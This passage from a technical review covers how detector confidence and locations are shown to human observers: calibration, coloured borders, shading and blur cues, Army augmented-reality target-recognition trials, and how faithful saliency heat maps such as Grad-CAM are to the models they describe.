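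The clearest result was that, with coloured borders, people edited boxes more often when the detector was uncertain about their position than when it was certain. With ordinary borders, people were less likely to edit a box the more uncertain the detector was. The instructions had asked people to pay particular attention to red boxes while still checking the rest, which may explain part of the effect.

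People who saw the colours also edited the most certain boxes less often than people who didn't. This saves time if the blue boxes are accurate, but is a form of automation bias if they are not. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues recommend sending some low-uncertainty boxes back for inspection and tracking how often they need correction.

The experiment does not show whether the colours affect the search for unmarked objects, because the quality score covered only objects that already had a box. It also used street scenes, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to satellite images. A search display that used these colours would need a careful legend, because red here means doubt about a box's edges, whereas Deza and colleagues used red boxes for people classed as armed. An observer used to that convention could read a red border as a strong detection and a blue one as a harmless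 object. Showing the class score as a number and doubtful edges as dashed lines would distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

### What a displayed 80% must mean

A label of 80% should mean that 80% of the marks with that label are right, but developers can truthfully attach several other percentages to the same system. With its threshold at 1.28, the example detector classifies 90% of all locations correctly, but at 1% prevalence only 8% of its marks are right. An observer who saw "90% accurate" beside a box could easily mistake it for the probability that the box contains a target.

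Developers check calibration by grouping past detections with similar scores and counting how many were correct. If the proportions don't match the scores, they can adjust the scale. A common method is isotonic regression, which Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used for their edge estimates. It sorts the checked cases by raw score and fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. If cases scoring around 0.7 were correct less often than those around 0.6, the method would combine the two groups and give both their average rate.

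Confidence labels adjusted on one collection of images may be inaccurate on another. A designer who knows how common the targets are in both collections can correct for that difference, but not for a detector that behaves differently on new terrain. Suppose 100 marks are labeled 80%, half in farmland and half in ports. If 95% of the farmland marks and 65% of the port marks are right, the label is correct on average but too low for farmland and too high for ports.

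High scores are harder to check when targets are rare. If the example detector were perfectly calibrated for 1% prevalence, it would give only about seven of 10,000 locations a probability between 75 and 85%. Collecting 50 such cases would require about 70,000 locations with known answers. Even then, if 40 of the 50 contained targets, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70 and 90%. Few developers could support a figure as precise as "83%" with data, so a display with a few broad grades would reflect the evidence better.

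Correct probabilities can also look discouragingly low. At 1% prevalence, only about 41 of the example detector's 1,080 marks would have a probability of at least 50%. An observer who dismissed the rest would dismiss 60 of the 90 targets the detector had marked. If colour intensity were proportional to probability, most marks would be almost colourless. Spacing the colours by raw score would make the weaker marks easier to rank, but designers would then have to explain in the legend that a half-strength colour does not mean a 50% probability.

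### When a confident mark is wrong

Kneusel and Mozer argue that people can come to trust an imperfect detector if its cues are graded and well calibrated. A faint mark where there is no target, like a low-grade warning, hardly counts as a mistake. But that trust also makes it harder for people to reject a strong mark that is wrong.

When the example detector draws identical boxes, an ideal observer gives every mark a likelihood ratio of 9. When it shows exact scores, 829 of the 990 false marks have a lower ratio, so the observer should reject them more readily. The other 161 have a higher ratio and are more persuasive than plain boxes. The scores also strengthen 66 of the 90 correct marks and weaken 24. Showing scores helps the observer overall, but it concentrates the remaining mistakes on false marks with high scores and targets with low ones.

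A false mark with a score of 3.0 has a likelihood ratio of 82. To cancel it, the observer would have to see evidence in the image that is 82 times as probable if the location is empty as if it holds a target. For a plain box, evidence nine times as probable would be enough. Requiring the stronger evidence is justified if the detector is calibrated and its errors are independent of the observer's. But when the same misleading outline has led both to the same error, a high score makes the observer more confident in it.

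People respond to a detector's apparent confidence. Patterson and Kunar's participants relied more on "present" than on "likely", and people in the simulated chemical plant obeyed most top-grade alarms without checking them.

Overconfident detectors make this problem worse, and detectors are more likely to be overconfident on unfamiliar images. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that calibration tends to deteriorate on unusual cases and on data that differ from the training data. Human checks are most valuable in these cases. An analyst who moves to a new region should inspect some high-scoring marks as carefully as doubtful ones until local results show whether the scores are still reliable.

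## Shading, dimming and blurring the image itself

Rings, asterisks and coloured borders can clutter a busy scene. A designer can instead change the image itself, by deepening its colour where the detector's scores are high or by dimming and blurring it where they are low. Observers then see the scores and the scene as one image, but some of the colour, dimness or blur they see comes from the detector rather than the camera.

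### From a score to a shade of red

Kneusel and Mozer's soft highlighting starts from the same smoothed score map as their boxes. The smoothing weights neighbouring scores by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 pixels, which favours broad areas of high scores over narrow ones. A patch counts as positive if it contains any part of a target, so a restaurant 100 pixels wide should produce high scores over an area about 200 pixels wide. If every score in that area were 1 and every score outside it were 0, the smoothed score at the centre would be 0.91. For an area half as wide, it would be only 0.47, and for a single high-scoring pixel it would be close to 0.

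The program then recolours each pixel, using a system that describes colours by hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and lightness. A grey pixel has no saturation. The program sets its hue to red and its saturation to the smoothed score, and leaves its lightness alone. If L is the lightness and S the score, both between 0 and 1, the new colour is:

red = L + S × min(L, 1 − L)

green = blue = L − S × min(L, 1 − L)

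The red and green values still average L, so software could recover the original grey, apart from rounding error. But the formula also makes the tint's strength depend on the image beneath it.

| Ground | Score | Red | Green and blue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey car park (L = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | Vivid red |
| Mid-grey car park (L = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Muted red |
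| Near-white roof (L = 0.9) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Pale pink |
| Black shadow (L = 0) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | Black |

The roof has a much higher score than the car park in the second row, yet it looks less red. This probably caused little trouble with restaurants, because the smoothed tint also covered the grey ground around them. A white boat on nearly black water would be harder, since neither would show much of the tint.

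Shading and boxes also differ when two targets are close together. After drawing a box, the program erases a 150-by-150-pixel area of the map, so a second target whose peak lies within 75 pixels of the first gets no box. With shading, one broad red patch would cover both targets.

### Darker digits for higher scores

Kneusel and Mozer first tested the idea in four experiments with grids of handwritten digits, in which online workers had to click on every 2. A simulated detector gave each digit a score, and the program drew high-scoring digits dark and low-scoring ones pale against a light blue background.

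In the first experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s among 100 digits. They found the 2s faster with better detectors. Even a detector with a d′ of 0.75 seemed to help, since people found their eighth target in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.4. But this detector didn't reliably change how long they took to find the fifth target, and Kneusel and Mozer admit that they tried several analyses before finding a benefit. In the next experiment, 37 people looked for a single 2 in grids of 49 or 100 digits. Each extra digit added about 30 milliseconds to the search without help and 16 milliseconds with a detector whose d′ was 2.56.

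The third experiment compared graded and all-or-nothing shading. In the all-or-nothing version, digits that scored above 0.5 were all equally dark and the rest were equally pale. The 41 participants found more targets with graded shading, but the effects were small to medium. This is the cleanest evidence that grading itself helps, because both versions changed the darkness of the digits and neither added an outline.

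In the fourth experiment, 31 people searched grids with no, one or two targets and decided for themselves when to stop. With better detectors they missed fewer targets and finished sooner, and they spent about the same time on empty grids regardless of the shading. But the experiment had no all-or-nothing version, and a buzzer sounded after every miss, so it cannot show whether shading is less likely than boxes to make people stop too soon.

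### Restaurants seen from above

A restaurant in a satellite image is harder to recognise than a digit on a plain background, even when the viewer is looking right at it, and a real detector's mistakes depend on what is in the picture. Kneusel and Mozer ran three further experiments with the satellite images and the trained network.

In the first of these, Experiment 5, every image contained one restaurant, and people clicked until they found it. Each of the 84 participants used two of the three displays (shading, boxes and no cue). Those who used shading and boxes took 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 with boxes. Those who used shading and no cue took 5.4 seconds with shading and 9.7 without a cue. People made an average of 3.6 wrong clicks per image with shading, 6.1 with boxes and 7.6 without a cue. They also found high-scoring restaurants sooner than low-scoring ones. This relationship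 was strongest with shading (a correlation of −0.43, compared with −0.25 for boxes and −0.09 for no cue), evidently because people used the depth of the red as a guide.

In Experiment 6, 90 new participants each saw 36 images, a third of which contained no restaurant, and could give up searching by pressing a button to report that there was none. In Experiment 7, another 90 people did the same task but could submit only one answer per image.

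| Measure | Shading | Boxes | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with repeated attempts (Experiment 6) | 70.7% | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| Time spent on an empty image (Experiment 6) | 11.3 s | 9.6 s | 9.4 s |
| Restaurants found, with one answer (Experiment 7) | 34% | 29% | 18% |

The detection rates in Experiment 6 are inflated for all three displays. A wrong click only sounded a buzzer and the search continued, so people could click on a suspected restaurant without deciding whether it was one. The detector's score reached 0.5 for about 76% of the restaurants, so someone who clicked on every box would have found about that share, which is more than people found with either cue. In Experiment 7, where people had to commit to one answer, detection fell by about half or more in every condition.

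The most valuable result concerns the other 24% of restaurants, which scored below 0.5. In Experiment 6, people found more of these with shading than with boxes or no cue, and the advantage appeared again in Experiment 7. Shading still gives these restaurants a faint tint, which can attract a second look. Boxes did not reduce detection of these restaurants compared with no cue, although the researchers had expected them to. However, two thirds of the images contained a target, so participants had good reason to keep looking when the boxes proved wrong. Kunar and colleagues found that detection of unmarked cancers suffered most when cancers were rare.

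The extra time on empty images would matter more in such a setting. If the rates from Experiment 6 held for 1,000 images, five of which contained a target, shading would add about 32 minutes on the empty images compared with no cue, and viewers would find 1.3 more targets on average. Compared with boxes, shading would add 28 minutes, and viewers would find 0.4 more targets. Whether the additional targets justify the extra time depends on what the target is.

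### False alarms per image and per patch

With one answer per image, Experiment 7 could also measure false alarms, which Kneusel and Mozer converted from a rate per image to a rate per patch. The conversion works as follows. Suppose an image has P patches and the observer judges each independently, with a false alarm rate of f per patch. The chance of getting through the whole image without an error is (1 − f) multiplied by itself P times. If F is the share of empty images on which people pick some spot, then:

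1 − F = (1 − f)^P

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/P)

P was 100 in the experiment, so people who pick a spot on 30% of empty images have an f of 1 − 0.7^0.01, or 0.36%.

Kneusel and Mozer say that the choice of P does not affect comparisons between displays, but it does affect the size of the differences. For example, if a cue raised hits from 18 to 34% and false alarms from 20 to 30% of empty images, d′ would rise from 1.93 to 2.28 with P at 100, a gain of 0.35. With no correction (P = 1), it would rise from −0.07 to 0.11, a gain of 0.19. The larger P is, the less a given increase in false alarms counts against a display. Independence is also a simplifying assumption that does not hold here, since people could choose only one place per image and presumably compared candidates with one another.

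When Kneusel and Mozer pooled all participants' answers, d′ was 2.70 for shading, 2.49 for boxes and 1.90 for no cue. The detector alone scored between 1.97 and 2.19, depending on its threshold, so people with either cue did better than the detector or unaided observers. The researchers suggest that people and the detector have different strengths. The detector analyses the fine detail of roofs and car parks, while people know that such restaurants tend to stand on major roads.

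These values do not fit the rest of the results, however. Kneusel and Mozer report that false alarms on empty images rose with both cues, with no reliable difference between shading and boxes. But the hit rates and pooled d′ imply that false alarms fell, from about 22% of empty images without a cue to 11% with boxes and 9% with shading. At least one of the reported results therefore appears to be wrong. The higher hit rates do not depend on how this conflict is resolved, and sensitivity could still have improved if false alarms rose moderately, as the imagined example shows. But the size of the improvement is uncertain.

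The evidence for a difference between shading and boxes is weaker still. Each person saw only eight images with a restaurant and four without one per display, so many people had hit or false alarm rates of 0 or 100%, for which d′ has no finite value. The researchers therefore added one imaginary "target" response and one imaginary "no target" response to each set. The average d′ was 2.60 for shading and 2.45 for boxes (p = .057). When they instead chose the number of imaginary responses so that the data followed a bell curve, p became .045. The difference in hits alone, 34% against 29%, had a p of .039. All three p values are close to the conventional limit of .05, and an experiment with more images per person could easily move them to either side.

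### What else differed between the displays

Experiments 5 and 6 give firmer support for shading over boxes, but they do not show which property of shading helped. Shading is graded, covers places below the threshold for a box, and draws no lines around the target. The threshold for boxes may also have been poorly chosen. Most of the boxes were false, and a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap between shading and boxes, just as a stricter binary alarm outperformed graded alarms in the simulated chemical plant.

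The online workers had seen only 20 small example pictures of the restaurant, and even with shading they missed two thirds of the targets when they could give only one answer. A trained analyst who can already recognise a target might gain less from any cue, or might make better use of a faint one. Of the 289 people who enrolled in Experiment 5, 100 quit, the program rejected 105 for leaving the browser window, and only 84 finished, so the results come from unusually patient participants. All three experiments also used one kind of building, which always filled roughly one patch. A detector for vehicles, ships and buildings would need a different amount of smoothing for each, and designers would have to decide whether to use one colour for all three.

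Kneusel and Mozer aimed to make the attention a place attracts increase linearly with its score. They note that a nonlinear relationship might work better, depending on the detector and the images, and that contrast or flicker might convey the scores as well as colour does.

### Glowing soldiers

The US Army has tested a soft glow as a way to mark detections. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) describes an experiment with active-duty soldiers and analyses data from 40 of them. In a virtual-reality headset, each soldier guarded a checkpoint while a figure in uniform walked towards it. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, and also report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier did this with a yellow box around the figure, with a soft yellow glow around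 it, and with no cue. The boxes and glows also wrongly marked three or four of the civilians, and neither cue showed how confident the system was.

The cues made no overall difference to how often soldiers mistook friend for enemy or how quickly they first looked at the figure. With the glow, they decided when the figure was 27.3 metres away, about the same as without a cue (27.7 metres) and slightly earlier than with the box (25 metres). They rated the glow significantly more frustrating than no cue (45 against 36 out of 100). The box scored 38, which was not significantly different from either. Several soldiers said that the glow hurt their eyes. The researchers suspect that its speckled texture, added to imitate a low-resolution headset, flickered as the figure moved.

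The soldiers' task left little room for any cue to help. A figure appeared on every trial, from one of four places, so nobody had to search, and the cue gave no information about whose side the figure was on. The box did not help either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against shading in a still image, where a tint does not flicker. But neither this experiment nor the digit experiments give any reason to think that a soft appearance is useful without the grades.

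In the side task, soldiers with the glow reported 90% of the civilians who appeared at a random moment, but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the approaching figure. The researchers consider this tentative evidence that a glow might reduce awareness of the surroundings, and the result deserves a follow-up.

The Army team dropped the glow in its next test, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024). The team kept the box and placed an estimate of the threat above it, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The estimate appeared either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots, and became more accurate as the figure approached. Neither version had much effect on the overall error rate among the 29 soldiers in the analysis.

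However, the estimates may have made soldiers less cautious about distant figures. The table shows how often each answer was wrong for figures that started far away and had the clearest camouflage.

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers called a figure an enemy only when they had fairly good grounds. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to training that warns against shooting at one's own side. With the dots, the caution largely disappeared. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the figure well. Soldiers had reason to want help at that distance, but the estimate was also least accurate there. These percentages have wide ranges of uncertainty, so the dots may have had a smaller effect than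 the table shows.

Graybeal reports an Army experiment in which augmented-reality cues substantially helped soldiers look for threats, but errors in the cues' position reduced the soldiers' performance. Smoothed shading may have the same weakness, because its deepest colour may lie some way from a small target. Lu, Duh and Feiner (2012), in *Subtle cueing for visual search in augmented reality*, found that their subtle cues worked well in outdoor scenes only within a narrow range of visual clutter.

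### Blurring everything else

Subtractive cueing keeps the area inside each detection sharp and weakens the rest of the picture. Photographers get a similar effect from a shallow depth of field, which keeps the subject in focus and blurs the background. Kosara, Miksch and Hauser (2002), in *Focus+Context Taken Literally*, adapted the effect to computer displays by blurring objects according to their relevance instead of their distance. Blur does not depend on colour, so it also suits black-and-white images and colour-blind observers. *Useful Properties of Semantic Depth of Field for Better F+C Visualization* reports a user study of the same technique, in which people perceived the blur very quickly and it guided their attention effectively.

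The comparison closest to an imagery analyst's work is Boursier's (2026) student thesis at the University of Lübeck, *Effects of Clutter and Cueing Methods in AI-supported Visual Search*. Twenty people looked for targets in aerial scenes with different amounts of clutter, first without help and then with either boxes or blurred surroundings. The two cues worked equally well in simple scenes, but in highly cluttered ones people responded faster and reported less mental effort with blur. This makes sense because boxes add lines to an already crowded picture, while blur removes some. The intended use is maritime search and rescue. *UAV-Assisted Maritime Search and Rescue* (Messmer, Kiefer and colleagues, 2024) explores the use of drones for this work.

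Blurring the background can hide targets that the detector missed. A box leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so a careful observer can still find an unmarked target there. Suppose a program blurs the background with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. A vehicle 40 pixels across keeps 91% of its contrast at the centre and remains visible as a smudge. An object 10 pixels across, such as a swimmer, keeps only 15% and may disappear into the waves.

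If the six boxes on a typical restaurant image became six sharp windows, they would cover 6% of it, and the other 94% would be blurred. About a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5 and would probably lie in the blurred part. A restaurant is large enough to stay recognizable under moderate blur, but a car would lose the details that identify it. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, found that relevant cues draw attention to themselves and impair the search for other targets, both on ordinary screens and in virtual reality. Blur could also make those other targets harder to see. A fair trial would measure how many unmarked targets people find with blur, with boxes and with the plain image.

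A designer can reduce the risk by blurring less, but it is not obvious how much blur is enough. In experiments at Kansas State University, moderately noticeable blur had little or no effect on perception or performance, but beyond a certain strength it changed people's eye movements and produced a kind of tunnel vision. *Visual Guidance with Unaware Blur Effect*, by Hata, Koike and Sato, reports that when blur was increased gradually, people looked towards the region that stayed sharp, even when they did not notice the blur.

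Guidance that observers don't notice is a poor choice for detection, though it might suit advertising or film. Observers can question a box they see, but if they don't know the display is guiding their gaze, they can't allow for its mistakes. They may also treat the fact that they looked at a place as independent evidence that something is there.

Dimming the area outside the detections is a gentler alternative. Halving every pixel value there preserves shapes and edges, but a dark ship that differed from the water by four grey levels would now differ by two. Another option is to weaken only distracting objects. *FocusAdapt* (2026) presents an augmented-reality system that suppresses selected objects according to how conspicuous they are, how closely they resemble what the user wants and how relevant they seem. In an early study, it reduced mental effort and made people more efficient while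 keeping useful context. In a search for rare targets, however, the objects that most resemble the target are also the ones an observer may most need to check.

### When the observer needs the original pixels

After finding a suspicious place, an analyst often still has to identify the object there, which may require comparing its brightness with that of known materials, studying its texture or measuring its length. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) gives as a reason for using boxes in its experiments that a box, unlike a heat map, does not cover the target. Soft highlighting does not cover the target either, but it changes how the target looks.

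A pixel's apparent brightness can change even when its lightness value is held constant. On a standard monitor, a mid-grey pixel emits almost the same light after it turns fully red, but a light grey one (L = 0.75) emits about 27% less. A light grey roof that gave off 2.4 times as much light as the mid-grey ground beside it gives off only 1.8 times as much once both are fully red. The picture therefore loses contrast where the detector is most confident, which is where the analyst will want to look closely.

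Kneusel and Mozer converted their colour images to greyscale because analysts look almost exclusively at greyscale images. Adding a red hue to a colour photograph would erase the real colours of paint, vegetation and soil. Changing the contrast or lightness instead would preserve hue but alter other evidence.

Blur interferes most with measurement. A blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels spreads a sharp edge over about 26 pixels, or 13 metres if each pixel covers half a metre. An object that lies entirely inside an unblurred window is unaffected. But if the detector's box cuts off the bow of a ship, the stern stays sharp while the bow fades into the water, making the ship's length harder to measure.

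Software can keep the original image intact by storing the shading or blur as a separate layer that the observer can remove with one key. Measurements should always use the original. Reports should also use it, because a colleague who receives only the altered version cannot restore blurred detail and may mistake the detector's emphasis for something the camera recorded.

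## How saliency heat maps are made and whether they point to the right place

Kneusel and Mozer could shade their satellite images because their network scored each patch separately. Many classifiers instead take in the whole image and produce one score per label, such as 0.94 for "lung lesion", with no location. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) explain in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that developers still build such systems because a label for a whole image is much cheaper than an expert's outline of every finding.

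To show a location, the developer needs a second calculation, called a saliency method. It runs after the classification and maps the regions that most influenced the score, usually as an overlay on the image.

### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used saliency methods, designed for convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over an image in many successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly some pattern is present at each place. The method starts from the feature maps in the last layers because their patterns tend to be meaningful, such as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their positions.

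1. Run the image through the network and keep the last feature maps (A₁, A₂ and so on) and the score y for the chosen class.
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, α.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, cell by cell.
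5. Replace negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

With Z for the number of cells in a feature map, steps 3 to 5 are:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(i, j)), summed over all feature maps k

Suppose there are two feature maps with four cells each. The gradients for the first are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so its weight, which is their average, is 0.5. The gradients for the second are −0.1, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.25, and its pattern counts against the class.

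| Part of the image | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Negatives removed | Divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative totals because those cells probably belong to other classes, such as a dog in a picture where the chosen class is "cat". The maps located objects less well without this step. But removing the negative totals also hides evidence against a finding. In this example, the bottom left lowered the score, but on screen it looks like a region that had no influence.

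Averaging the gradients loses information too. In the top right, the two patterns are equally strong and their gradients are 0.4 and −0.4, so their effects cancel. Grad-CAM still shows 0.5 there, because it applies each feature map's average gradient everywhere. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so it would show zero there.

Software can also turn a heat map into a box. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On a standard collection of photographs, this method gave the wrong class or a badly placed box for 56.5% of images, while the class alone was wrong for 30.4%. A box on a screen may therefore come from a classifier not trained to locate anything, and it looks the same as a detector's box.

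### Gradient, occlusion and attention maps

A gradient map extends the calculation in step 2 back to the pixels. It shows fine detail but is often speckled and hard to read.

To make an occlusion map, the program covers one part of the image after another with a grey square and records how far the score falls. This is easy to understand, but it takes a lot of computing when the image is large and the square is small, according to *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray*, a review of methods for locating signs of tuberculosis. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) compared saliency maps for a system that recognises AI-made photographs in product reviews. An occlusion map took 45 seconds per image, while versions of Grad-CAM took less than 0.2 seconds.

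Attention maps come from transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on the others. The map shows these weights, either from the last layer alone or combined across all layers by a method called attention rollout. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the weights are not specific to any class. A bright patch could have counted for cancer, against it, or towards some other label.

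### How the display changes the map

Programs commonly divide each map by its own maximum, as in the last column of the example, so the colors show where the map is strongest but not how strong it is. The picture would be identical if every value were a hundred times smaller. An image with a cancer score of 3% can therefore have as vivid a red spot as one with a score of 97%. Designers can avoid this by using one fixed scale for all images or by showing no map when the score is below a threshold.

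Enlarging a heat map makes small targets hard to locate. According to Saporta and colleagues, software typically stretches a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells over a chest X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell then covers about 143 by 143 pixels, and smooth enlargement spreads a single hot cell over a spot up to 286 pixels wide. A nodule 30 pixels wide could be anywhere under that spot, and two nodules in neighbouring cells would merge into one spot.

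The map also has to be drawn over the same area of the image that the network received. Kuturin and colleagues gave their network only a central square of each photograph, but their scoring program at first stretched the maps over the full frame. They measured location by average precision, which is 1.0 when a map ranks every pixel of the target above all others. Correcting the mistake raised average precision from 0.398 to 0.489 for the map they preferred. A display with the same fault would shift most of the hot spots on a long, narrow satellite image.

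Colour can add boundaries that are not in the data. A rainbow scale runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and people see abrupt steps between these hues even where the values rise smoothly. A gradual rise to a peak then looks like a set of rings, and a viewer could mistake the edge of a ring for the border of a lesion. Yellow is also lighter than red, so middle values may stand out more than the highest ones. A single hue that changes steadily in lightness avoids both problems.

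An overlay also partly hides the image beneath it. At 50% opacity, it halves the image's contrast, as dimming does. Making the overlay transparent where the map's values are low limits this loss to the highlighted areas. A map beside the image covers nothing, but the viewer has to match positions by eye.

Some displays leave out the weaker parts of a map. The tuberculosis screening overlays in *Development and validation of a deep learning model* show only regions that reach the 70th percentile of strength. Kuturin and colleagues measured what is lost with such a cut-off by blanking the lowest 80% of each map for 368 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region.

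| Measure | Full map | Lowest 80% blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision for altered pixels | 0.486 | 0.434 |
| Share of the map's total strength inside the altered region | 0.278 | 0.476 |

The cut-off concentrated the map on the altered region but removed some of that region's weaker parts. For comparison, a random map had an average precision of about 0.21. A percentile cut-off also keeps the same share of every image, regardless of the target's size. Here it kept the top 20%, although the altered region covered only 8.4% of the median photograph. Unless a map is blank, the cut-off keeps part of it even when the image contains no target.

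### Two ways a map can mislead

Some classifiers have learned to detect a collapsed lung by recognising the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier would probably miss patients who had not yet been treated. An accurate map of it would highlight the drain, even though the drain is the wrong evidence. Another map might highlight the collapsed lung, which would look reassuring but would not show what the classifier had used.

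*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, calls a map plausible if it matches what a clinician expects and faithful if it reflects the model's actual calculation. The map of the drain is faithful but implausible. According to the review, maps that are plausible but unfaithful, like the map of the lung, are more worrying because nobody can tell them by eye from accurate maps of a sound model.

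Expert approval therefore cannot establish that a map is faithful. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians rated 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays at 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility and found that 95 at least partly matched the expected region. All 100 came from correctly classified images, where clinicians would be most likely to approve of the maps. Even without that selection, clinicians would have given the top score to an unfaithful map that happened to cover the lesion.

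A map that misses the target is also ambiguous. Saporta and colleagues explain that the model may have used the wrong region, the saliency method may have shown the model's region inaccurately, or both. A developer who assumes the map is accurate could reject a good model.

A detector can rely on misleading evidence that has no single location for a heat map to highlight. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues trained separated real from AI-made photographs almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.9999. But the real photographs were in one file format and the AI-made ones in another. When the researchers converted the AI-made images to the format of the real ones, the detector's average precision fell to 0.7254. Compression leaves traces all over an image, so even a faithful heat map would probably have shown only scattered, meaningless-looking spots.

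### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. A map that reflects what the network learned should change greatly as the weights are replaced.

Scrambling the model's layers changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps. It hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back to the pixels, or from a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and involves no training. Maps from integrated gradients, which includes the image's own pixel values in its calculation, still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had scrambled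 several blocks of layers, so a viewer might not have noticed anything wrong.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the scrambling test's result depends on the task and the data, which made the verdict on particular methods less certain. Guided backpropagation also passed on specially constructed tasks, including some where images contained several objects but only one determined the label. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, almost any map will highlight the object, whether or not the network has learned anything. Passing the test shows that a map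 depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The study by Saporta and colleagues is a standard reference on whether saliency maps point to the right place, although the networks it tested are now several years old. It compared seven saliency methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The main comparison used only images in which the classifier had correctly recognised the finding, so that classification errors would not count against the maps.

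Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but worse than the radiologists. Its brightest point fell inside the outline significantly less often than the point a radiologist chose for seven of the ten findings, with no significant difference for the other three. Measured by overlap with the outline, Grad-CAM was worse than the radiologists on five findings and better on two.

Accurate classification did not guarantee an accurate map. The classifier recognised medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Maps were worst for small findings and complicated shapes, and the gap between the maps and the radiologists was largest for lung lesions. Overlap tended to be better when the classifier was more confident, but the correlation was weak (0.29), so a high confidence score is only a slight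 reason to trust the location.

### Removing what the map highlights

Comparing a map with an outline of the target shows whether the map falls on it. To find out whether the model used the highlighted region, researchers usually change that region and measure how the model's score changes. In a deletion test, they remove parts of the image, starting with those the map marks most strongly. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve of score against the amount removed. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most strongly marked parts first. The score should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

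*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to a classifier that identifies three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. It compared ordinary training with training that also rewarded consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping an image, for example, would flip its map. Neither version learned from tumour outlines.

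| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's strength inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved closer to the tumours, but the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on whether they described the model better. The differences in those tests were no larger than the typical variation between groups of patients.

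The most striking results were for pituitary tumours. With ordinary training, the classifier recognised about 95% of them, but the map's brightest point was inside the tumour only 7% of the time. Earlier research had found that tumour type in this collection can be predicted from other clues, such as which slice of the brain the image shows. Maps that point away from the tumour may therefore correctly show what the classifier relied on.

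Removal tests have their own weakness, because an image with holes in it is unlike anything the network has seen. Poolpol and colleagues showed how much this matters using seven methods and a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked out patches in the order of the Grad-CAM map, the deletion score was 0.347, hardly better than the 0.355 for random order. When they instead excluded the patches from the network's attention calculation, the score was 0.336 for the Grad-CAM order and 0.512 for random order. The black patches had probably disrupted the network so badly that their position made little difference.

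Grad-CAM and a version of attention rollout that uses gradients were consistently the two strongest class-specific methods, but which ranked first depended on how the researchers removed the patches. The classifier chose the correct label out of three only 57% of the time, so the ranking may differ for a more accurate classifier.

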